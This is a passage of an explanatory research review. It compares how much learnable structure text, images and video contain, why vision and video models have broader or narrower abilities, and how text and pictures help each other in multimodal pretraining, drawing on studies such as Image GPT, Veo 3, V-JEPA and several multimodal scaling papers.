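
*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) later improved the method and applied it to five billion tokens each of several kinds of data. Random and repeating strings contained little structure, images a substantial amount, and text the most. The improved method produced the same ranking, but this is not yet an independent confirmation, because the research groups overlap and the images were again small and greyscale.

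### A trillion tokens of each

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used the formula instead of training new models. They took the constants for text from Hoffmann and colleagues and those for images and video from Henighan and colleagues, with some corrections. They then estimated how much structure a learner could extract from a trillion tokens using 10²⁵ operations, about the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Language again had the most structure and images the least.

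The table applies the formula to their constants, assuming unlimited computing power to keep the arithmetic simple. At 10²⁵ operations, the figure for text would be about 12% lower.

| Data | b | D₀, in millions of tokens | Structure in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1,490 | 11.2 gigabytes |
| Images, 32 by 32 learned tokens | 0.560 | 163 | 1.7 gigabytes |
| Images, 16 by 16 learned tokens | 0.441 | 44.4 | 1.7 gigabytes |
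| Video, learned tokens | 0.718 | 179 | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 | 0.6 gigabytes |
| Images, 16 by 16 pixels | 0.820 | 89.4 | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.566 | 2.66 | 0.2 gigabytes |

Learned tokens are codes for patches of an image, and using them means the model has to handle much less of the fine detail. Switching from pixels to learned tokens nearly triples the score of the 32-by-32 images and cuts text's lead over them from about 18 times to about 6.5 times, as the parity view predicts. But the score doesn't include what the separate network that produces the codes had to learn.

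The constants for text are Hoffmann and colleagues' original values. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the figure for text is 8.8 gigabytes, still about five times the highest figure for images. The other rows are less certain because they extrapolate to a trillion tokens from the small models and limited data of Henighan and colleagues. The value of b for raw pixels also rises from 0.566 to 0.820 and then falls to 0.399 as the pictures get larger, which suggests the fits are loose.

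A bigger difficulty is that a trillion tokens of text and a trillion tokens of video do not cover the same number of events. At the rate Google uses for Gemini, a trillion video tokens would hold about 380 million ten-second clips like the one of the falling cup. One 14-token sentence about each clip would come to 5.3 billion tokens of text. By the formula, that text would contain only 0.27 gigabytes of structure, less than a third of the video's 0.9. This is a rough illustration, because Google's video tokens differ from those behind the scaling law, but it shows that text can contain more structure than video for the same number of tokens and still contain less for the same events.

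Comparing datasets with the same number of tokens makes sense for an engineer with a fixed computing budget, because the compute needed for training depends on how many tokens there are. The ranking is therefore decent evidence that text has a lot of learnable structure per token, but not that it exposes human thought.

### Structure that nobody wrote

Finzi and colleagues also found high epiplexity in data with no human author. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. They trained networks to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later.

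Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, which the networks learned quickly. Rule 30 produces a result that looks random, and the loss never fell. Rule 54 produces small shapes that travel along the row and collide, and the loss kept falling as the networks learned how the shapes behave. Rule 54 scored high on structure, and rules 15 and 30 scored low. All the structure in rule 54 came from running an eight-bit rule many times, so a high score doesn't by itself indicate human thinking.

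The score also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with computing power as networks learned more about the shapes and their collisions, then dropped abruptly past a certain computing budget. By then the best model wrote out the intermediate rows and had probably found the rule itself, which takes far less space to describe than a catalogue of shapes. In natural data, by contrast, Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to keep revealing more structure at any realistic budget. Even so, part of what they measure in text or video is the shortcuts that a limited learner needs because it can't compute the underlying process.

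Rearranging data can also change the score. The researchers wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is hard, while the reverse is routine. Models that saw the position first ended with a higher loss but learned more structure, even though the players' thinking was identical in both versions.

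Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the digestion view, because leaving information out raised epiplexity. Each training example began with a table of probabilities for eight symbols, followed by 512 symbols generated from it. With the whole table visible, a network only had to look up the probabilities. When the researchers hid some of the columns, the network also had to learn to infer the missing probabilities from the sequence, and epiplexity rose. It fell again when they hid all eight columns, because the network no longer needed to learn to use the table.

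People leave many such gaps in ordinary text, like the usual colour of an elephant or the identity of a culprit. A model may therefore learn some of the structure in text by reconstructing what writers left unsaid, which is close to the opposite of inheriting work they had already done.

### Whether more structure means better training

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, and that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. When they trained their chess models further on 50,000 examples, the ones that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving puzzles.

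Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the link between epiplexity and broad ability as "largely untested" before their work. They trained separate models on five kinds of text: general web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, medical papers and research papers from other sciences. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, though with only five data points this is borderline significant (p = 0.05). They then built a method that favours high-epiplexity text during training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tests with this method, 42.8% with the best rival method and 42.2% with no selection.

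*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for artificial data generated by computer programs. Models trained on output with more epiplexity tended to later predict Wikipedia text better (rank correlation 0.64), while their final loss on the artificial data was almost unrelated to their performance on Wikipedia. But epiplexity was a poor guide for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, the final program gave better results than an earlier candidate with more epiplexity.

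So epiplexity seems to be a useful rough guide to which text will train a better language model. None of these experiments shows that it can predict which modality will produce broader abilities. Su and colleagues compared only text datasets and used written tests, which a model trained on images could not take.

### Recordings and descriptions of the same events

The published studies compare web pages with unrelated images and chess games, so the datasets differ in subject and format as well as in human involvement. To isolate the effect of people having already interpreted the information, researchers would need to compare recordings of events with written descriptions of the same events.

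Finzi and colleagues define conditional epiplexity, S_T(Y|X), as the length of the best program for predicting Y when the learner already has X. They had in mind tasks such as labelling pictures, where X is the picture and Y is the label. Information in X can replace part of the program. Noguer i Alonso gives the example of simulated market data, whose epiplexity can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code.

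Suppose a camera films thousands of tabletops with objects on them and stops just before anything moves. Let V be the film and W a description by a witness who has seen only that film. Let Y be what happens next, such as whether the cup falls and where it lands. The measurement would be

S_T(Y|V) − S_T(Y|W)

The first program has to find the cup, the table and the tilt in the pixels before it can predict anything. If the witness has already done that work, the second program should be much shorter, and the difference in length, in bits, would be the amount of work saved. The comparison is fair only if both programs predict about equally well. Otherwise the second might be shorter because the witness left out something that mattered, such as the angle of the table.

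Even if the difference were large, the researchers would have to test whether a human was necessary by replacing the witness, once with software that logs each object's position and tilt, and once with an automatic compressor that shortens the film to the length of the description. If either saved the learner as much as the witness did, any compact record would work as well, as the parity view suggests. The human descriptions would directly support the digestion view if they saved much more, especially on outcomes the witnesses had not known they would need to predict.

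Text is at a disadvantage in this comparison because a learner that starts from nothing must also learn enough English to use the descriptions, which lengthens the second program. The researchers could keep the vocabulary small, or film so many events that the added length becomes minor. They could not solve the problem by starting from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned human concepts from its training text.

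## Why training on pixels and video has produced narrower abilities

Models trained on pictures and video have lagged behind models trained on text, though the gap has narrowed. In 2020 GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples, while a model trained on pictures needed extra training for each new task. By 2025 Google's video generator Veo 3 could attempt dozens of visual tasks from an instruction. Researchers have trained models on pictures and video for years, so there is some evidence about why this took five years longer and why these models still do so little outside vision.

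### Models that learned without words

*Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of training on text and training on pixels. Chen, Radford and colleagues took nearly the same network as GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019, and trained it to predict pixels instead of words. Full-sized photographs would have made the sequences too long, so the team shrank each picture to between 32 and 64 pixels on a side and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. The network, called Image GPT, then predicted the pixels row by row, without labels.

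The researchers tested what Image GPT had learned by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on its internal activity, a method known as a linear probe. The classifier sorted small pictures into ten categories with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 94% for a well-known network trained on labelled photographs. On the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the largest Image GPT, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0%. Another method, which learns by comparing altered copies of a picture, reached 76.5% with 375 million parameters.

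The activity most useful for classifying images was in the middle layers of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather information about the whole picture and the later layers use it to predict the next pixel. Image GPT learned to tell dogs from cats only to help it predict pixels, and the researchers had to train a classifier to extract that knowledge. A language model has the advantage that its outputs are words, so it can express what it has learned about dogs directly in its answers.

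In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) found a way to give a picture model new tasks without retraining it. They turned 1.64 billion images into 420 billion tokens, arranged them in "visual sentences" of up to 16 images, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next token. A user who wants a depth map shows the model seven photographs, each followed by its depth map, and then an eighth photograph. The model then generates a depth map for the eighth.

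This worked for many visual tasks. The model located key points on objects more accurately than three systems built for that purpose (81.2%, against 78.6% for the best of the three), although it had not trained on the test dataset. It could relight a scene, and it sometimes continued abstract patterns like those in IQ tests. But when the examples were meant to show counting, it treated them as a change of style and drew an apple shaped like a pear. It also failed on sequences of digits. Bai and colleagues blame some of the failures on the prompts, because a few pictures often don't make clear what the user wants. They say their model was too small to settle whether broad abilities would emerge from visual data.

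The training data contained no text, but it included many human labels in the form of pictures. Some images had boxes drawn around objects or skeletons drawn over people, and the team made some visual sentences by grouping photographs from the same ImageNet category.

Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, came closer to training on raw footage. They trained their models, called Toto, on about a trillion tokens of unlabelled video and photographs, not far short of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Labels were still hard to keep out. In most of their work, the researchers avoided one common type of tokenizer because its training relies on a network that had learned from ImageNet's labels.

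After further training on labelled examples, the largest Toto model classified 75.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly and named the action in 74.4% of short clips. A medium-sized version learned to locate a ball hidden under other objects on a grid of 36 squares and was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an earlier specialised system. In the only test that went beyond vision, a robot arm using the smallest Toto model to process images picked up a cube in 10 of 16 trials, compared with 12 when it used a vision network designed for robots. In both cases, the researchers had trained a separate controller on 240 demonstrations.

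### The price of predicting every pixel

After Image GPT, most developers stopped predicting raw pixels and turned to compressed image tokens or other methods. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how much computing power the original approach would need. They trained models of several sizes with the same amount of computing power and noted which size did best. Repeating this with larger amounts shows how a developer should divide extra computing power between a bigger model and more data.

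The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is about 20 for text, but it was more than 400 for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each token contains. The word "cat" implies an animal with fur and whiskers, while a single grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. Their explanation is close to the digestion view's account of why text is efficient, but it would apply to any compact code for objects, no matter who or what produced it.

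The best balance also depended on the task. If C is the computing budget, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training tokens, the fits were

Classifying pictures: N ∝ C^0.56, D ∝ C^0.44

Completing pictures: N ∝ C^0.49, D ∝ C^0.51

No single training plan is best for both recognising things and drawing them. With 100 times as much computing power, a developer who wants a good classifier should make the model 13 times larger and use 7.6 times as much data. For a model that fills in the missing half of a picture, the model should be 9.5 times larger and the data 10.5 times as much. The difference grows as computing power increases. At 10²⁴ operations, the projected best amount of data for 32-by-32-pixel pictures is 4.1 billion images for classification and 16.4 billion for completion.

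Raising the resolution from 32 to 64 pixels on a side barely improved classification at the larger budgets, but it clearly improved the completed pictures. A dog's shape is visible in a tiny image, and the extra pixels mostly add texture.

Yan and colleagues forecast that a model trained on 64-by-64 pictures with 10²⁴ operations would classify 84.9% of ImageNet correctly. Other methods reach a comparable level with 2,000 to 5,000 times less computing power. Yan and colleagues expect the pixel approach to become feasible within five years, by about the end of 2030, because the computing power behind the largest AI models grows four- to fivefold a year. They think the internet has enough pictures, so the obstacle is computing power.

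One of their projections, for a model trained with five times the computing power of their earlier runs, was 46.39%, and the model scored 46.41%. But the forecast for 10²⁴ operations assumes almost 3,000 times as much computing power as they used to train any model. A high-definition video frame also has about 500 times as many pixels as the pictures in the forecast. A large company could already pay for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which is about a sixth of what it took to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but it has little reason to do so while cheaper methods classify pictures just as well.

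### Giving a video generator new tasks

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's video generator, Veo 3, a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it generated carried out the task. One instruction was to turn the edges in a photograph into black outlines and make everything else fade away. Google had not built Veo 3 to detect edges.

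The researchers tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves. They work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the outcome, but they reported many low scores.

| Task for Veo 3 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100% |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 100% |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 92% |
| Complete a four-by-four sudoku | 67% |
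| Show objects falling on Earth | 50% |
| Cover each object in its own flat colour | 33% |
| Show each step of rolling a burrito | 25% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 17% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8% |
| Get a walnut out of an aquarium without passing through the glass | 8% |

No earlier model trained mainly on pictures or video had done so many kinds of task without extra training. Among these tasks, Veo 3 did best at changing how a picture looks and worst where one wrong step spoils the result. It got the walnut out of the aquarium in 92% of attempts, but usually by letting something pass through the glass.

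Larger tests on seven of the abilities gave similar results. Within ten attempts, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about three months earlier. That is fast progress, but a success within ten attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Allowing ten attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. When Veo 3 had to line up the animals in a picture, it produced the right number within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, but guessing a number from one to nine at random would succeed 69% of the time.

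Veo 3 had more difficulty with visual analogies, which required it to identify how one object changed and apply the same change to another. It handled changes of colour and size, but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations.

Wiedemer and colleagues compare these results to the early days of GPT-3, which also performed worse than specialised systems at many tasks before language models replaced most of those systems. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with ten attempts, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. The comparison with GPT-3 is fair as a description of 2025, but most of what Veo 3 could do was still some form of seeing or drawing, whereas GPT-3's successors could handle tasks in fields as different as law and mathematics.

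### How much the words helped

Veo 3 is not a pure test of learning from video, because it also relies on language. People paired its training videos with text so that it could respond to written requests. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite each request before sending it to the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the language model and the video generator as one system, and they accept that the solutions to some tasks, such as the sudoku, probably came from the language model.

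To check whether the rewriter was solving the tasks and passing on the answers, they gave the starting images for three important tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model that also accepts images. It could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a task in which a robot drives to a blue area, so the rewriter probably did not solve them either. The check doesn't cover the other tasks, and it can't rule out the influence of what the video generator itself learned from captions.

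*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (January 2026) illustrates the same problem with a falling apple. A video model may show the apple falling because it has inferred that unsupported apples fall, or "simply because the text prompt told it to". The person who writes "a falling apple" has already predicted what the apple will do. Several of the Veo 3 prompts also state part of the outcome. For example, the prompt for the falling objects was "The objects fall due to gravity", so the model had to show how they fall but did not have to predict whether they would.

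The wording of the prompt affected Veo 3's results even when it didn't reveal the answer. On the symmetry puzzles, rewording the instruction changed the model's success rate by as much as 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. The model also separated objects from their surroundings better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (0.74 against 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The researchers suspect this is because film-makers often use green screens. If they are right, Veo 3 learned a human convention from the training footage itself.

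### Physics that video teaches and physics it doesn't

If watching is a good way to learn about the world, video models should at least understand how objects move. The evidence that they do is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different things.

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved and collided according to simple laws. The models predicted motion well when speeds and sizes were within the training range, but failed outside it. They seemed to match each new case to the most similar training example instead of applying a general law.

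Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using a method from research on infants. Psychologists show a baby two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, and check whether the baby looks longer at the impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out in the first scene but not in the second. Garrido's team, which included LeCun, ran a similar test on V-JEPA, a video version of the architecture LeCun proposes. V-JEPA predicts a summary of the coming frames, not their pixels, so the researchers measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual summaries.

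V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third, compared with 50% for guessing. A video model that predicted pixels did little better than an untrained network, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than that. A version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video still scored above chance.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of physics. A smaller V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects had vanished or changed shape. In one set of tests, it scored 98% on whether objects have something to rest on, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It did not clearly beat untrained networks on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model processed too few frames per second to follow such events.

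The comparison with other models is weaker than it looks. V-JEPA and the pixel model differed in their training data as well as in what they predicted. The language models had to identify the impossible video, whereas V-JEPA only had to show a higher prediction error on it. The language models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

These findings are compatible with Kang's. A baby can notice that a ball has disappeared without being able to calculate where it should have gone, and V-JEPA did poorly on collisions, where the exact path matters most. Models seem to learn from video what usually happens to objects, but not the laws they would need to predict what happens in unfamiliar conditions. *World Models*, a June 2026 survey, similarly describes current video generators as capturing regularities "that correlate with physical behavior" without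 enforcing physical laws.

How impressive a generated video seems depends on how strictly it is judged. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs as obeying gravity, conserving momentum and showing the ball deform on impact. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, and withholds the gravity point if, for example, an object floats. A video of a cup falling slightly too slowly might pass such a test, but it would fail a test that compared the cup's motion with the correct motion.

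*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a larger model that LeCun's group has since trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on just 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, the model could plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had not encountered before, if someone supplied the intermediate goals. This is good evidence that watching video supplies much of what such tasks require. But the researchers had to connect the model to a language model before it could answer questions about a video.

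### Which explanations fit

Some of the apparent gap comes from the choice of tests. Researchers gave Image GPT and Toto visual tasks, which could not have revealed any wider ability. The format of a task can also favour either language or video models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes typed out in characters, but struggled when given the same kind of maze as a picture. However, tests that favour language can't explain why Veo 3 failed at reflecting and rotating shapes, which are about as visual as tasks can be.

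A lack of computing power explains more. The table estimates each training run with the same rule as before, six times parameters times tokens.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image GPT, largest version | Pixels | 6.8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Bai and colleagues | Images and video frames | 3 billion | 0.4 trillion | 0.8 × 10²² |
| Toto, largest version | Video and images | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.7 × 10²² |
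| Chinchilla | Text | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 59 × 10²² |

Chinchilla was trained with 28 to 90 times as much computing power as the vision models, so its greater breadth is unsurprising. But the largest Image GPT had more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2, which could translate and summarise passages without extra training, though badly. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

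More computing power may also improve video models less than text models. Rajasegaran and colleagues found that Toto's loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0378, where C is computing power, compared with C^−0.048 for GPT-3. Ten times the computing power would cut the loss by 8% for video and 10% for text. Henighan and colleagues had found that video improved faster than text, but they subtracted the unpredictable part of the video loss, and the formula for Toto does not. Toto's slower rate may therefore only mean that more of a video is unpredictable. Rajasegaran and colleagues also say that the Toto and GPT-3 curves are not directly comparable.

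The explanation with the most direct support is that models waste effort on irrelevant detail. Image GPT's most useful representations were in its middle layers, pixel models need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as text models, and higher resolution improved textures far more than recognition. V-JEPA's success on physics tests also suggests that models do better when they can ignore what they can't predict. This explanation favors the parity view, because engineers can change what a model has to predict.

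But removing the detail has not produced broad abilities so far. V-JEPA 2 drops much of it and was trained on more than a million hours of video, yet it is still a model for understanding video and planning movements. The exact form of the prediction also doesn't seem to matter much. When Rajasegaran and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on ImageNet, one that predicted codes from a fixed vocabulary reached 61.3% accuracy and one that predicted the values of image patches directly reached 60.6%. At least for recognising pictures, this weakens the suggestion that text came first because it gives a model a finite list of tokens and exact probabilities.

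Video most obviously lacks any statement of goals and causes. In the small example of the pear-shaped apple, Bai's model had no way to learn that the pictures were about counting, which a person could have told it in one word. V-JEPA 2 had trained on video of many hands picking things up, but it could plan for a robot only after training on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, a tiny fraction of its total training. *World Models* leaves open whether watching can ever be enough, or whether a model must also act and see the consequences.

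Words easily convey goals and causes, as the digestion view would predict, and the broadest video model so far, Veo 3, learned from words as well as video. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Wiedemer and colleagues don't say how large Veo 3 is or how much video it learned from. It may be broader than the model from Bai and colleagues because of its captions, its size, or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by training two video models of Veo 3's size on the same footage, one with captions and one without, and giving both their tasks as example pictures instead of written instructions.

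## What language adds to vision, and vision to language

Several teams have run controlled experiments on how text and pictures help each other in training. They train models on mixtures of the two, varying the amount or kind of one, and test how well the models handle the other.

### Adding text to pictures, and pictures to text

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, used networks with 2.3 billion parameters that learned text by predicting the next token and pictures by diffusion, which means recovering a picture that has been mixed with random noise. In one series of runs, every model trained on 50 billion image tokens, or about 195 million pictures at 256 tokens each, while the amount of web text varied from zero to 200 billion tokens.

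Each increase in text improved the models' answers to questions about pictures. The largest relative gains came on questions that need outside knowledge and on reading text and charts. These improvements could occur even if text taught the models nothing about vision, since the questions and answers are in words. The fall in image loss is stronger evidence that text helped with vision. The loss fell even when the models generated pictures without a prompt, so the text had done more than help them follow instructions.

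The model with the most text had also trained on five times as many tokens in total. But extra training can't be the whole explanation, because adding pictures didn't help language. The researchers trained other models on 50 billion tokens of text and up to 200 billion tokens of image-understanding data, which teach a model to describe pictures, and language scores dropped slightly. Training models to draw pictures made little difference to how well they handled language or answered questions about images.

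The team then applied these results to two models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. One model's training data was 70% text, 25% describing pictures and 5% drawing them, while the other's was 50%, 25% and 25%. The model trained on more text followed drawing instructions slightly better (0.482 against 0.467 on one test) with a fifth as much drawing data, although its image loss was a little worse.

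Training on text before images can also weaken a model's use of images. Many developers train a language model first and add vision afterwards. With the number of image tokens held equal, a model first trained on images 60% of the way through training answered 40.7% of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 41.4% for one trained on images from the start. Models with a longer text-only stage later gave less weight to image tokens, which the researchers call "vision laziness".

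The researchers trained models on text, describing pictures and drawing pictures, one after another, in all six possible orders. None of these orders worked as well on visual tasks as mixing all three. Someone who holds the grounding view might have expected starting with pictures to work best, since children see for a long time before they talk. The result is only weak evidence against that view, though, because the picture stages used captions and the models never acted on anything.

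### Are captions to blame?

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* attributes most of the harm to language to the wording of captions, which differs greatly from ordinary prose. Five months earlier, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained models on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. A model that also trained on raw video, with no captions, predicted web text slightly better than a model trained on text alone. The one trained on captioned pictures did worst. Among the several sets of captions they compared, those least like web text did the most harm.

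Captions can't be the only cause, though. In another experiment, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* combined web text with pictures that mostly had no captions, and photographs and video still made models slightly worse at language. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and video by 0.052. The researchers attributed both increases to competition for the network's limited capacity. Across the two studies, the effect of raw video on language ranged from a slight gain to a slight loss, so video didn't teach the models much about language.

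*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one clear exception. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. The average score on 16 text tests hardly changed. But models trained with pictures did better on mazes and maps described entirely in words, and their lead grew with model size.

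The grounding view would predict this, because people seldom describe a room's layout in full. But some of the text in the captions and documents also describes what is next to what. Training a model on the same captions and documents without the pictures would show whether the pictures made the difference.

Wu and colleagues also estimated how far such data can replace text. With 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, a model needed about 10% less computing power on text to reach the same text loss, but about 17% more in total, because training on the pictures and captions took more computing power than it saved.

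### Why larger models need relatively more pictures

Tong and colleagues also worked out how the best model size, N, and the best number of training tokens, D, grow with computing power, C:

Language: N ∝ C^0.47, D ∝ C^0.53

Vision: N ∝ C^0.37, D ∝ C^0.63

To see what this means for a model of a given size, we can remove C. For language, C grows as N^(1/0.47), so D grows as N^(0.53/0.47), or N^1.13. For vision, D grows as N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70. Dividing one by the other gives the relative demand for vision data:

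D(vision) / D(language) ∝ N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

When a model grows 100-fold, from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the best amount of text grows about 180-fold and the best amount of vision data about 2,500-fold. The ratio of vision data to text therefore grows by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. At 1 trillion parameters, it has grown by a factor of 1,000^0.57, or about 51. These factors are relative to the ratio at 1 billion parameters, so the last one doesn't mean that a 1-trillion-parameter model needs 51 times as much vision data as text.

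The gap narrows in sparse models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In these models, the data exponents were 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. By the same arithmetic, the ratio grows only about 5-fold at 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold at 1 trillion. When Tong and colleagues let training determine how a sparse model's experts specialised, far more specialised in text than in images. They conclude that language needs more parameters and vision needs more data.

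The exponents are too unstable to support much of an argument for the digestion view, which would explain the gap between vision and language by saying that a model has to see a great many pictures of cups before it can pick out what the word "cup" already picks out. Wu and colleagues got data exponents of about 0.35 for text and 0.31 to 0.38 for multimodal data, which leaves almost no gap. They fitted the loss on captioned pictures and documents, while Tong and colleagues measured how well a model recovers pictures from noise. How much data vision needs depends on the task, as Yan and colleagues found with raw pixels. The figures for 1 trillion parameters are also extrapolated very far from training runs of up to about 10²¹ operations.

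These results may not be a clean comparison between language and vision, because both Meta studies by default passed every picture through SigLIP 2, an image encoder that had learned from captions, before the network received it. Text might help vision only because the encoder had already organized pictures roughly the way people describe them. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* checked this by repeating its main experiments with raw pixels. Text still improved every visual measure, and pictures still did little for language.

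### What a model learns about pictures from reading

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, asked which kinds of text prepare a model for vision. They trained language models on text alone, then attached an image encoder and gave each model the same brief training on images. Any difference in the final scores should therefore come from the text.

The first comparison used 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, food or computer code. The models that were best at counting objects and judging space and depth had trained on code, mathematics or academic papers, or on writing about subjects such as art and food. The researchers then varied the proportions of reasoning text and visual description. Adding reasoning text kept improving visual scores until it made up 75% of the mixture. Text describing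 visible things helped at first, but its benefit soon levelled off. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

Code is a surprising help because it describes almost nothing visible. When Han and colleagues had a language model sort passages by content, it labeled 97% of the code as reasoning and less than 4% as visual.

This gives some support to the claim that text exposes the steps of human thought, because descriptions should have helped most if text helped vision mainly by reporting how things look. But code and mathematics are also more strictly organised than ordinary prose. Han and colleagues suggest that this structure could itself prepare a model for pictures, which show objects whose parts have fixed relations to one another.

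The gains were modest. The best mixture scored 32.7% on questions about pictures, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture in the same search. In a larger test, with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, a mixture with more reasoning text scored 38.6%, compared with 37.3% for one with less. The researchers also asked models to explain their answers. The share of explanations that another model judged sound rose from 4.5% when none of the training text was reasoning about code to 9.5% when all of it was. Some of the improvement may not involve vision, since Han and colleagues found that models can "hack" visual tasks by using language.

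Text seems to contribute much more to a model's reasoning about pictures than to its perception of them. Reasoning text improved visual reasoning with all three image encoders tested, two of which had been trained without captions. No specialised kind of text reliably helped models read small print or notice what was in a picture, and general web pages worked best. These perceptual abilities depended more on the image encoder and on later training with pictures.

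### How much a caption is worth

The first careful test of whether captions help a model learn to see suggested that they do. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared two methods that differ mainly in their use of words. CLIP learns to match a picture with its caption, and SimCLR learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. The team trained both on the same images and tested how well each could then classify pictures from other collections.

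Trained on about 120,000 photographs with carefully written captions, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0%. With five captions per picture, CLIP reached 61.3%. But on 100,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with their posted titles as captions, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. People who post a photograph rarely describe what it visibly shows. The researchers estimated that one descriptive caption was worth five from Flickr.

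When a captioning program rewrote the Flickr captions, CLIP's score rose from 34.7% to 54.8%. The program had learned from human captions, so the improvement still depended on human writing. Even so, human writing was a poor guide to pictures unless the writer had set out to describe them.

With enough data, CLIP outperformed SimCLR on every collection, and more images hardly improved SimCLR. The team tested up to 2 million images and concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images.

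The result changed at a thousand times that scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained image-only and caption-trained models on the same 2 billion web images, then connected each to the same language model and asked it questions. At 2 billion parameters, the caption-trained model led by 53.0% to 50.8%. But the caption-trained models improved little above 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and had overtaken them by 5 billion. After further training, the largest image-only model averaged 55.2%, close to the 55.4% averaged by SigLIP, a caption-trained model that had seen more than five times as many images.

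This is good evidence for the parity view. With enough pictures and parameters, a network can learn without captions most of the distinctions that captions would have given it. But the evidence covers only the first stage of answering a question, in which the image-only model turned each picture into a set of numbers. A language model trained on trillions of words then used those numbers to produce the answer.

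### Who chose the pictures?

The image-only models had no captions, but people had still prepared their data. Every picture came from a curated collection of images that people had posted on the web alongside text. About half of the pictures contained writing, such as labels and signs.

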